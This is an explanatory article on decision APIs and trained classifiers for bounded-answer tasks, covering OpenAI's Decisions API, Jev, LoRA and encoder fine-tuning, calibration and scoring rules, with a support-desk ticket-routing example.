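OpenAI announced the Decisions API at its DevDay conference in late September 2026, released a beta by 6 October and made the API generally available on 22 October. It is built with GPT-6 Luna. A developer sends context and one or more questions with their allowed answers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, lists its uses as checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring text and images against a rubric. OpenAI calls the three answer types predicate (for a yes-or-no question), choice and score.

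Jev has the same three types, as Willison (2026) points out in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, but it doesn't accept images. When Willison asked the Decisions API whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0. The answer is right, but a user couldn't apply temperature scaling to it because zero has no logarithm.

The context can be text, images or JSON, so the support desk could send a customer's account record without turning it into prose. Developers can also put images in the instructions for a question, so a shop asking whether a returned product is damaged could include a picture of an undamaged one. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, one request can contain up to 400 questions, twice the limit in the beta. OpenAI also added prompt caching for context that many requests share, and a connection to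 GPT-Live for voice applications.

OpenAI says the service is up to ten times faster than GPT-6 Luna through the Responses API, its interface for generating text. This is a best case, and the ratio depends heavily on the length of the text reply it is compared with. At the speeds assumed above, a text reply would need about 135 tokens to take ten times as long as reading the answer directly. The desk's 25-token JSON reply would take only 2.7 times as long, so a tenfold gain on short replies would have to come partly from something else, such as faster hardware or shorter queues.

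OpenAI published statements from five customers:

| Customer | Task | Reported result | Compared with | Cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Routing business documents | About 5 times faster, same accuracy | Responses API | 30 insurance certificates |
| Datadog | Rating the risk of agents' shell commands | 40 times faster at the 95th percentile, comparable accuracy | "Available frontier models" | Not stated |
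| Ramp | Matching AI costs to the work that caused them | 4 times faster, 30% cheaper, no loss of accuracy | GPT-6 Luna | Not stated |
| Sierra | Not stated | About 3 times faster, 90% cheaper per call, no drop in customer outcomes | Its previous approach | Not stated |
| Speak | Choosing the next action in a language lesson | Delay cut from 1.4 to 0.13 seconds | Not stated | Not stated |

Box's test is too small to show that the accuracy is the same. Even if a method gets all 30 certificates right, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%. Datadog's figure is for the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish. Its comparison is with frontier models, which may be much larger than GPT-6 Luna, so it doesn't isolate the gain from skipping text. Ramp's comparison is the most direct, because Ramp names the same underlying model. OpenAI also chose which customers to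 quote. In Chen and colleagues' independent test, the Decisions API was slightly less accurate than GPT-6 Luna writing its answers, but gave better probabilities.

These results don't show how the service works. OpenAI says that it "focuses Luna's intelligence on questions with bounded answers", which could equally mean plain answer reading, further training of Luna on decisions, or a new output layer that produces probabilities for the options directly. OpenAI charges for input tokens only, which suggests that the service writes no text, but that is true of all three designs. Chen and colleagues, not OpenAI, describe the Decisions API as the same model behind a different interface, answering in a single forward pass.

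### Closed models without a decisions endpoint

Several smaller companies offer comparable services. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef alongside Jev and the Decisions API. The list, from 20 October, includes nothing from Anthropic or Google.

For a closed model without such an endpoint, reading the answer depends on whether the API returns token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI and Google provided them for some models, for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, while Anthropic's API didn't provide them. Access can change with each new model, so a developer has to check the current documentation. If probabilities are available, the developer can limit the reply to one token and request a list of the most likely tokens. The desk's five letters will usually all be on the list, and any that is missing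 must be less likely than the last token listed. This method uses one output token, but it doesn't work if the model has to reason before it answers.

If the API returns only text, the developer can ask for a number for every option. Chen and colleagues did this with all seven closed models they tested through text interfaces, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each model wrote a value *v*_k for each option in JSON, and the program divided it by the total:

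*p*_k = *v*_k / Σ_j *v*_j

If the model writes 90 for billing, 10 for technical, 20 for account and 5 for sales, dividing each number by the total of 125 gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.04. An option the model leaves out gets zero. The desk gets the same kind of result as it would from answer reading, but the model has to write the numbers, which took GPT-6 Luna an average of 40 output tokens per request. These numbers also have the weaknesses of any confidence a model states in text. A desk that wants the token probabilities can switch to an open model, if it is willing to run the model or pay a hosting company that returns these probabilities.

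## Training a small model for one task

A support desk that runs its own open model can also train it on past tickets. The model learns from these examples what the desk means by each label, including any unwritten rules. It can be much smaller than a general model because it answers only one kind of question.

### From old tickets to a working classifier

The desk first fixes its list of teams and decides the hard cases, such as who handles a payout that failed after the customer changed their bank details. It then collects tickets labelled with the correct team. Most come from its routing records, where the label should be the team that resolved the ticket, since the first team assigned may have been wrong. Two people should also label the same few hundred tickets independently. If they agree on only 90%, the desk should clarify its definitions before training the model, which would otherwise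 learn from inconsistent labels.

Next, the desk divides the tickets into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and uses the test set once, at the end. In *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*, Ji (2026) trains a small model to choose between a company's internal documents and a Google search, and warns against splitting the data without shuffling it. If the file lists all the examples for one tool before the other and the developer cuts it in half, the model trains on one tool and is tested only on the other. Messages from one conversation resemble each other, so the support desk should put them all in the same set. The most recent month makes a good test set, since the model will have to handle tickets newer than its training data.

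The developer then chooses a base model, which has already learned a lot about language from general text. During training, the program runs the model on a few tickets at a time and adjusts its weights to reduce the log loss. If the model gives a ticket's correct team a probability of 0.2, the loss for that ticket is 1.61, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. One pass through the training set is an epoch. After too many epochs, the model starts to memorise individual tickets, so the developer checks it on the validation set after each epoch and keeps the best version.

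If the model does well enough on the test set, the desk puts it into service, keeps checking its accuracy and retrains it when the tickets change.

### Encoders with a classification layer

An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, but it can't write a reply. It processes each word using the words on both sides, while a typical text-generating model can use only the words before it. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. RoBERTa has nearly the same design but more training, and DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT.

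The standard version of BERT represents a whole ticket as a list *h* of 768 numbers. The developer adds a classification layer, which computes one score for each team:

*z* = *Wh* + *b*

With five teams, *W* is a table of 5 × 768 = 3,840 weights and *b* is a list of five numbers. The same exponential formula as in answer reading turns the scores into probabilities. The new weights start at random values, while BERT's roughly 110 million existing weights start from their pretrained values. Training usually adjusts both sets.

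This model represents "billing" only as a row of *W*. It never receives the team's name or description, so it can learn what the team does only from examples. But one encoder with four classification layers can answer all of the desk's questions in one pass over the ticket.

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, but the average ticket has 800. The desk would have to shorten its tickets or choose a newer encoder such as ModernBERT, which accepts about 8,000.

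### Generative models with LoRA

The other common design starts with a model that generates text. Adjusting all of its weights takes a lot of memory, because the training program has to store several extra numbers for each one. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights *W*, the adapted version is

*W*′ = *W* + (α / *r*) *BA*

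*B* is a tall, narrow table with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α controls the size of the change. A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million weights. With *r* = 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. After training, the developer can add the result to *W*, and the model then runs at its original speed. The developer can instead keep the small tables, known as an adapter, in a separate file. The desk could then use one base model with a different adapter for each question.

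In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) used LoRA with *r* = 16 and α = 32 to train Qwen3.8-27B to give a higher probability to the token for the correct option. They then used answer reading to get its decisions, so a desk that already uses answer reading can keep its prompt and code. The model has 27 billion parameters, which is small only compared with the largest general models. Training took about an hour per task on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and used up to 56 GiB of memory.

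### Labels from a general model

A desk without good records can use a general model to label its tickets, then train a small model on those labels. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The desk pays to use the general model once for each training example instead of once for every ticket. A general model can also write examples of rare cases. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a test of ways to give agents access to tools, used one family of models to reword the training requests and another to check the results. Ordinary code computed the labels, so they didn't depend on either family of models.

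Random labelling errors do limited harm, because the small model is also trained on many similar tickets with correct labels. Consistent errors are worse. If the general model assigns every failed payout to the technical team, the small model will learn to do the same, probably with high confidence. A test set labelled by the same general model would hide the mistake, because it would measure only whether the two models agree. People should therefore label the test set, even if a model labels everything else.

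Models are likely to make consistent errors when a label's name doesn't make its meaning clear. Šuppa and Kopčan describe a collection of hateful posts in which human annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. The label applied to 150 of the test posts, but Jev, which apparently took the name literally, gave it to only 85. GPT-6 Luna had similar difficulties through the Decisions API, and scored below the published methods on all 17 test sets where Šuppa and Kopčan ran it. They blamed Jev's shortfall mainly on unstated conventions. A desk that used Luna to label its training data would probably pass such misunderstandings on to the small model.

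OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also restrict customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A ticket classifier for internal use doesn't obviously compete with either company, but a decision model for sale might. Qwen3.8-27B's Apache 2.0 licence has no such restriction.

### Encoders against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, trained three encoders and compared them with two prompted general models on four public datasets. IMDB contains film reviews and SST-2 short passages from film reviews, both labelled positive or negative. AG News has four news topics, and DBPedia has 14 categories such as company, village and album. The encoders' training sets ranged from 25,000 examples for IMDB to 560,000 for DBPedia. The general models received a list of the labels and had to answer with a number. The few-shot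 prompt also included one solved example for each label.

The measure is macro F1. For one label, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the average over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The results, as percentages averaged over three runs, were:

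| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| DistilBERT | 92.7 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 99.4 |
| RoBERTa | 94.8 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 96.2 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, few-shot | 96.5 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 98.4 |

The general models outscored the best encoder only on IMDB, by less than two points. Claude with examples in the prompt tied with BERT on SST-2. On news topics, every encoder scored at least 2.7 points higher than both general models, and adding examples made Claude slightly worse.

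Valdes Gonzalez ran the encoders on a small cloud server with two virtual processors and no GPU, and used the general models through their vendors' APIs. The next table shows the time in milliseconds within which 50%, 95% and 99% of requests finished, without examples in the prompts:

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 480 / 1,122 / 1,207 | 147 / 192 / 227 | 197 / 286 / 573 | 203 / 361 / 783 |
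| DistilBERT | 235 / 519 / 656 | 98 / 124 / 143 | 108 / 161 / 516 | 133 / 217 / 307 |
| RoBERTa | 622 / 1,467 / 1,699 | 133 / 207 / 249 | 189 / 279 / 485 | 206 / 381 / 673 |
| GPT-4o | 345 / 546 / 901 | 377 / 591 / 1,057 | 411 / 694 / 1,249 | 406 / 610 / 926 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,313 / 1,869 / 2,568 | 1,394 / 2,048 / 2,755 | 1,435 / 2,298 / 4,551 | 1,128 / 1,677 / 2,395 |

These figures show a much smaller latency advantage for the encoders than the one to two orders of magnitude stated in the abstract. GPT-4o's median time was 1.5 to 4 times DistilBERT's. On IMDB, which has the longest texts, BERT and RoBERTa were slower than GPT-4o. A GPU would have made the encoders faster, at a higher price per second.

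The difference in cost was much larger. A million requests cost between $5 and $33 with an encoder, and between $192 and $2,702 with a general model. The encoder figures cover only the time the server spends on requests, at $53 per million seconds, and leave out training and labelling. Training adds little, because the best version always came after the first epoch, which took less than an hour on an A100 GPU even with the largest dataset. Labelling tens of thousands of examples by hand could cost far more.

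All four datasets are at least ten years old, and the general models may have seen the test answers in training. That would have raised their scores, so it can't explain why the encoders did better. The amount of training data is a more serious limitation for the support desk, which may not have 25,000 checked tickets, let alone 560,000. The study also didn't measure calibration or what happens when labels change. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gaps in accuracy and cost may now be quite different.

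### Harder labels and fewer examples

Šuppa and Kopčan tested newer models with far less training data. They selected 13 tasks from recent research papers on which Jev, using only a prompt, did worse than the paper's own method. Each approach then got the same 500 training examples, plus a validation set of 376 to 1,000. They measured how much of the gap to the published result each one closed:

gap closed = (score − Jev's prompt-only score) / (published score − Jev's prompt-only score)

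On LifeTox, a task about unsafe advice, Jev began at 78.4 and the published method scored 96.5. The best encoder reached 94.4, closing 88% of the gap, and Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA reached 96.4, closing 99%. Across all 13 tasks, the median share of the gap closed was 59% for encoders and 97% for LoRA. LoRA was significantly better than the best small trained model on nine tasks and significantly worse on none, though Šuppa and Kopčan ran it only once per task. Encoder training was unstable on one task about the order of events in news stories, where scores ranged from 23.1 to 41.5 depending on the random starting point.

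The same labels can also improve a model without training it. Šuppa and Kopčan closed 72% of the gap by using them to rewrite Jev's questions and fit a simple formula to its answers. A desk with 500 labelled tickets therefore has little reason to choose an encoder for accuracy alone, although the low running cost may still justify one.

Training helps a lot when there are hundreds of labels with uninformative names. In one test, the task was to identify which of 737 attack techniques a cybersecurity report described. The trained method ranked the correct technique first in 77% of cases, compared with 44% for Jev.

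With very few examples, training can make results worse. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports results on eight datasets with 64 labelled examples. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a zero-shot method, which uses no labelled examples, on all four opinion datasets, scoring 86.1% against 92.9% on SST-2. It did better on the other four, scoring 81.5% against 63.6% on TREC-6, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they require. This is probably because "positive" and "negative" mean much the same everywhere, while TREC-6 has its own categories. However, the TREC-6 score had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, so a team with 64 examples could easily end up with a poor model.

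### Small models that choose tools

An agent's choice of tool is a similar decision, but the list of options may be much longer. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022. They used 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a benchmark that covers more than 16,000 online services a model can call. The small model passed 77.55% of 1,100 test requests, compared with 26% for ChatGPT.

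That comparison is much less impressive than it looks, because the ChatGPT baseline is old and the small model had trained on ToolBench's format. ChatGPT also judged the answers, and the test didn't require the tool calls to run. Jhandi and colleagues warn that the model may not work as well with other tools.

*Beyond Plain MCP* provides a more useful test, using LoRA to train a decision model with 4 billion parameters to select the tools an agent would need. On 79 tasks with 42 available tools, the share of tasks for which the model found every necessary tool rose from 89.9% to 100%. On versions of the tasks reworded by another model, the share rose from 87.3% to 96.4%. But the trained model took 1.6 seconds to consider 30 tools, while a prompted general model with 26 to 27 billion parameters took less than a second. A small model may not be faster if the software around it is slow or it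 has to process each option separately.

Some small models can run on a phone, which avoids network delays. According to Google's *FunctionGemma*, training a model with 270 million parameters on phone commands, such as turning on the flashlight, raised its accuracy from 58% to 85%.

A generative model can use the description of a tool that was not in its training data, unlike an encoder with a fixed classification layer. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful choices. The trained model did better on ToolBench than Llama-4-Maverick, an older model with 402 billion parameters, and worked with new collections of tools.

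### New labels, changing tickets and retired models

If the support desk creates a refunds team, its encoder needs another row in *W*, trained on relabelled tickets. A new product may have no old tickets to relabel. A general model can assign tickets to the new category from a description until the desk has enough examples, and staff can check its answers and use them to train the encoder.

Very sparse data may not be worth training on. In *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026), a small trained model for ranking tools had fewer than 0.15 examples per tool on ToolBench. Adding it lowered a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.834 to 0.823.

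Tickets can also change while the labels stay the same, which is known as drift. A new payment provider may bring unfamiliar error messages, or a scam may cause a wave of complaints. The classifier still assigns each ticket to one of its teams, often with high confidence. A sudden change in the number of tickets per team may be a warning, but it could also mean that customers really have different problems.

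A more reliable check is to have staff label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. With 200 tickets a month and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points. The desk would probably notice a fall to 90%, but could easily miss one to 93%. Corrections to misrouted tickets are easier to collect, but they include only the mistakes someone noticed. If staff get used to accepting the model's choices, retraining on the routing records can reinforce its errors.

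An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, and tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares it to a private copy of someone else's software that needs more work after every new release. The desk can keep using an old version of an open model, but the vendor of a commercial service decides when to withdraw old versions.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its page listing products it plans to retire. On 7 May 2026, the service closed to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July, it stopped accepting training jobs from those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Sawers (2026) points out that only a year earlier, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as "the tailored option".

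Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI plans to retire fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026 and recommends the standard GPT-5.4 nano as a replacement. In May, a developer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the service supported only GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, so customers who switch to GPT-5.4 nano would have to go back to prompting. A company training its first classifier now has to use an open model or another vendor's service.

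## Small models built to answer any structured question

If the support desk added a refunds team, its encoder would have to be retrained. A decision model would need only a line describing the team, because it receives the question and the allowed answers with each ticket. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) explains that a new question or list of answers gives the model a different decision to make without changing its weights.

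A prompted general model is just as flexible, but the maker of a decision model can devote all of the later training to improving its probabilities.

### Labels as sentences

The idea is several years older than the term "System One". In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019), Yin, Hay and Roth treated classification as textual entailment, the task of judging whether one text implies another. For the support desk, the first text is the ticket and the second is a sentence such as "This ticket is about billing". The model scores one sentence for each team, and the ticket goes to the team whose sentence scores highest. Because the label is ordinary text, the model can score labels that were not in its training data.

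Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues extended this approach in *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (2023). They converted 33 classification datasets with 389 classes into pairs of this kind and trained one small encoder on all of them. Makers of decision models still use much the same method. They collect many unrelated decisions, write the options out in words, and train one model on everything.

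Entailment needs a separate pass for every label. The desk's four questions cover five teams, five urgency levels and two true-or-false statements, so the model would read each 800-token ticket 12 times. It also scores each team separately, so it might give 0.9 to both billing and account. A model that reads all the options together can compare them.

### General models with further training

According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), most models that followed Jev are text-generating models adapted to score letters or markers for the options. For example, Microsoft-Decision-1 began as Qwen3.5-9B, and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, from the team behind the open-source vLLM Semantic Router, began as Qwen3.8-27B.

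A decision model can be trained much as Šuppa and Kopčan adapted Qwen3.8-27B to one task at a time, by raising the probability of the correct option's label. But its training set has to cover many subjects and many ways of describing the options, so that the model has to use the description and can't do well by memorising what one company means by "billing".

Because this training is a separate step, a developer can repeat it on a newer base model. In *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, Smith (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to move Decision-1 to its own MAI models and to OpenAI's models. Smith also warns that a decision model can pick up errors from a larger model that helped train or test it, as a ticket classifier can when a general model labels its training data.

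A model can compute probabilities for the options directly, instead of for letters that label them. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) distinguishes models that use the existing token scores from models with a new output layer, or prediction head. Strands Decider 2B has a new output layer. According to Roitman, its makers replaced the layer that scores the vocabulary with one that scores the model's internal representation of each option. This avoids any preference for the letter A and allows more options than there are one-token labels.

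The order of the options can still affect the result. A typical text-generating model can't look ahead, so its representation of each option can reflect the options before it but not those after it. *Narrow Decision Models* notes this about Decision-2.0-Kai, a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family as Vega. The paper's own design, NDM-Block, reads the options for all the questions in one pass and allows comparisons among options for the same question.

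### Compact models and Laya's token budget

Some developers start with a much smaller model. In *Beveridge*, Jothi (2026) added a decision network of 3.5 million parameters to the encoder ModernBERT-large, for a total of 398 million. The model answers up to 15 questions about a document in one pass. Small models tend to be weak at arithmetic, so Jothi's system labels numbers and dates in the input and uses ordinary code (a rule engine) to supply exact facts.

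Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters, is about the same size. It accepts the same types of question as Jev and has separate versions for English and other languages. A model this small needs short inputs to stay fast, and Laya's developers saved space on the options. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, found that the released code gives all the options a shared budget of 192 tokens. With *K* options, the code cuts each one to

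max(4, (192 − 16) / *K*) tokens

Rounded down, the formula gives:

| Options | Tokens for each option |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 50 | 4 |

The support desk would never notice this with five teams, because 35 tokens are enough for a full sentence about each, but an agent choosing among 50 tools would have a serious problem. If two tools have descriptions that begin "Returns a list of", the code may cut both off before "invoices" and "customers", and the model then has little except their position to tell them apart. Laya did far worse than Jev when Li tested it with 50 similar tools.

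The model gives no warning when this happens. It still returns 50 probabilities that add up to 1, and a developer who had tested it with ten tools would have no reason to expect a problem. Starting each description with its most distinctive word would help. The developer could also divide the tools into five groups of ten and have the model choose a group, then a tool within it. This would allow 35 tokens for each group and 17 for each tool, but it takes two passes, and the second can't correct a wrong choice of group.

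### Comparing a text with each option

CLM-8B, which researchers at Stanford and NVIDIA developed, never puts the text and the options into the same prompt. Roitman describes how the researchers kept the weights of Qwen3-8B fixed and trained two small networks on top of it. One turns the text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and the other does the same for each option. The program then measures the cosine similarity between the text and each option, which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If *s*_k is the similarity for option *k*, its probability is

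*p*_k = exp(*s*_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(*s*_j / τ)

Here τ is a temperature, with the same role as *T* in temperature scaling. Suppose the similarities for the failed payout are 0.62 for billing, 0.50 for account, 0.45 for technical, 0.20 for sales and 0.10 for other. Billing then gets a probability of 0.66 with τ = 0.1 and 0.89 with τ = 0.05.

During training, each text is paired with its correct option, and the correct options of the other texts in the batch serve as wrong answers. The loss falls as the text becomes more similar to its own option than to the others. Contrastive models are named for this contrast between right and wrong pairs. The training teaches the model to rank options, but Roitman warns that a similarity score isn't automatically a calibrated probability. Its meaning depends on which wrong answers the model saw in training and which options are on the list.

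The main advantage is that the program can compute the options' embeddings once and store them. Descriptions of ToolBench's 16,000 online services, at 50 tokens each, would add 800,000 tokens to a prompt, while CLM-8B would process only the request and then compare it with the 16,000 stored embeddings, which is very quick.

But the model has to compress the whole ticket into one embedding without knowing the options. The embedding may lose a small detail that distinguishes two options, such as whether a refund is late or refused. Roitman suggests using a contrastive model to shortlist options and a model that reads the text and options together to choose among them.

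### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a model reads 100 tickets that it can't tell apart, and 80 of the customers want a refund. The model should give each ticket a 0.80 probability that the customer wants a refund. Whether it learns to do so depends on how the training program scores its answers.

Let *p* be the true frequency and *q* the probability the model reports. Its squared error is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is yes and *q*² when the answer is no, so the expected Brier score is

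*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's report. The other term is zero when *q* = *p* and positive everywhere else, so the honest probability gives the lowest score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The absolute error, which is the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, doesn't have it:

| Reported probability of yes | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
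|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.183 | 0.23 |
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

Training on absolute error would push the model to output a probability of 1.00, even though it is wrong on a fifth of these tickets. Scoring only whether the answer is right wouldn't help either, because every probability above 0.5 gives the same answer.

Log loss is also proper, and it is the standard loss for both training classifiers and pretraining language models. This may be why general models often give good probabilities before post-training. A maker of decision models can therefore use an existing proper scoring rule, but has to apply it to the right kind of question and avoid later training that rewards something else.

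The choice between the two rules still affects training. On a yes-or-no question where *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the size of the correction is proportional to *q* − *y* with log loss and to 2(*q* − *y*)*q*(1 − *q*) with the Brier score. If the model reports *q* = 0.99 and the answer is no, those values are 0.99 and about 0.02. Roitman argues that the Brier score's smaller corrections at the extremes protect against overconfidence. They also make a model slow to unlearn a confident mistake.

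Training with a proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. The model may be too small to distinguish cases that differ in relevant ways, or the training labels may be wrong.

### Reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions

TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). Almeida describes its aim as "epistemically honest probabilities". The company hasn't published the procedure, but according to Roitman, it has disclosed that it uses proper scoring rules and trains only on structured decisions whose outcomes it can check.

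Supervised training is enough when a model gives a probability for every allowed answer in one pass, because the scoring rule directly determines how each probability should change. It isn't obvious what reinforcement learning would add in that case. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model first produces something that has no correct version to copy, such as written reasoning. *StartLux-Decision* uses it for decisions where the model can reason before it answers.

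A published method with a similar name, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, shows how the reward can work. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c*. With *r* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Roitman writes the reward as

α*r* + (1 − α)(1 − (*c* − *r*)²)

where α sets the balance between accuracy and calibration. Take α = 0.5 and a model that is right 70% of the time. If it reports a confidence of 0.95, its average reward is 0.714. If it reports 0.70, the average rises to 0.745.

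Without the reward for accuracy, a model could get the full reward of 1 by giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of zero. With α = 0.5, the same response gets only 0.5.

Nobody outside TypeSafe can check whether RLCD uses a reward like this. Roitman describes OpenJev-RLCD, which starts from Qwen3-1.7B, as the first open implementation of the method. But Roitman also says it uses supervised training followed by temperature scaling, so good results from it wouldn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary.

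### Calibration on somebody else's tickets

In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) objects that no training method can calibrate a model for data it has never seen. Two companies that send Jev the same email and the same question get the same probability, even if spam is common at one and rare at the other.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model is well calibrated on tickets from a desk where half are refund requests, and it gives an ambiguous ticket a 0.80 probability of being one, which is odds of 4 to 1. At another desk, only one ticket in ten is a refund request, so the odds before reading the ticket are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. If the wording is equally strong evidence at both desks, the correct odds for this ticket at the second desk are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31.

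Molas's title overstates the problem for clear cases. A ticket that gets 0.999 from the same model should still get 0.991 at the second desk. The desk could also state in the question that about one ticket in ten asks for a refund, but it would have to test whether the model uses that information properly.

Molas recommends treating Jev's probabilities as scores and recalibrating them on the user's own labelled examples. Temperature scaling isn't enough for a yes-or-no question because it leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged, and in this example 0.50 should become 0.10. The desk needs a method that can also shift the scores up or down, such as Platt scaling. When Li fitted Platt scaling to half the cases in a test of document relevance, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the other half fell from 22 percentage points to 3 for Laya, and from 21 to 10 for Jev.

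### Jev

A request to Jev contains a state and a set of typed questions. Jev's name for a yes-or-no question is "noul". Three of the desk's questions would look like this, in the format that Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, sets out:

```json
{
  "model": "jev-latest",
  "state": {
    "ticket": "My third payout this week has bounced...",
    "failed_payouts_last_7_days": 3
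  },
  "questions": {
    "team": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Which team should handle `ticket`?",
      "criteria": {
        "billing": "Payments, payouts and refunds",
        "technical": "Bugs and outages",
        "account": "Login, access and plan changes",
        "sales": "Pricing and new contracts",
        "other": "Anything else"
      }
    },
    "urgency": {
      "type": "score",
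      "instructions": "How soon does the customer need help?",
      "criteria": ["No deadline", "This month",
                   "This week", "Tomorrow", "Today"]
    },
    "refund": {
      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Does `ticket` ask for a refund?"
    }
  }
}
```

For the team question, Jev returns the chosen option, a probability for each of the five options and a confidence value. For urgency, it returns an expected level instead of a chosen option, along with the probabilities and confidence value. Jev numbers levels from 0, so the desk has to add 1 to match its own scale of 1 to 5. For the refund question, Jev returns only a number between 0 and 1.

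According to TypeSafe AI's documentation, Jev evaluates questions in parallel and in isolation, and adding questions barely affects the response time. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,170 public software projects that call Jev. Their uses include filtering content, scoring attributes, choosing an agent's next action, and selecting tools or models.

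Almeida's claim that Jev "*can't* hallucinate" is true only in the sense that Jev can't return an answer outside the list. It can still wrongly send a billing ticket to sales and give that answer a probability of 0.97.

According to Jev's documentation, as reported in Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), the model can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. The yes-or-no question "Did the customer have at least three failed payouts in the past week?" requires both comparing dates and counting. The desk's own code should count the failed payouts and put the result in the state, as the request above does with `failed_payouts_last_7_days`. The code can then check whether the count is at least three, so Jev needs the number only as background for other judgements.

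Long inputs are another weakness. TypeSafe AI explains in *Jev*, its announcement of version 1.14, that it limits the length of inputs because the model is less reliable on longer ones. Developers can now remove the limit with a setting that TypeSafe labels a "danger zone". Similar settings turn on image input, which the earlier version supported without TypeSafe saying so, and a new answer type that draws a box around something in an image. TypeSafe doesn't vouch for any of these features in finished products.

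The company promises 60 days' notice before it withdraws version 1.13, and 30 days for 1.14. A desk that has fitted a correction to one version has that long to test the next. Even within one version, five of 1,080 decisions changed when Li repeated them a day later.

TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's weights, size or training data, and when Botmonster Tech reviewed the model in September 2026, it had no model card or public benchmark score. The company dislikes public benchmarks, but with version 1.14 it released some internal results comparing Jev with open models. It keeps the test questions secret and warns that the results probably favour its own models. Li points out that without knowing the training data, nobody can tell whether Jev's near-perfect scores on some popular datasets are partly due to training on them. *TypedBench* (2026) adds that existing evaluations hadn't directly tested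 the calibration claim.

### Other decision models

Liquid AI, Perplexity and Cloudflare have released open decision models. A dash in the table marks a detail not given by Roitman, by *StartLux-Decision* or by k33g (2026) in *One day, one feature*.

| Model | Base model | Parameters | Open weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid d1 | – | 3 billion (d1-3B) | Yes | Text and typed questions |
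| Perplexity Decider | – | – | Yes | A state and structured questions |
| Cloudflare Clef | – | 27 billion, or 9 billion for the faster version | Yes, under Apache 2.0 | A state and structured questions |

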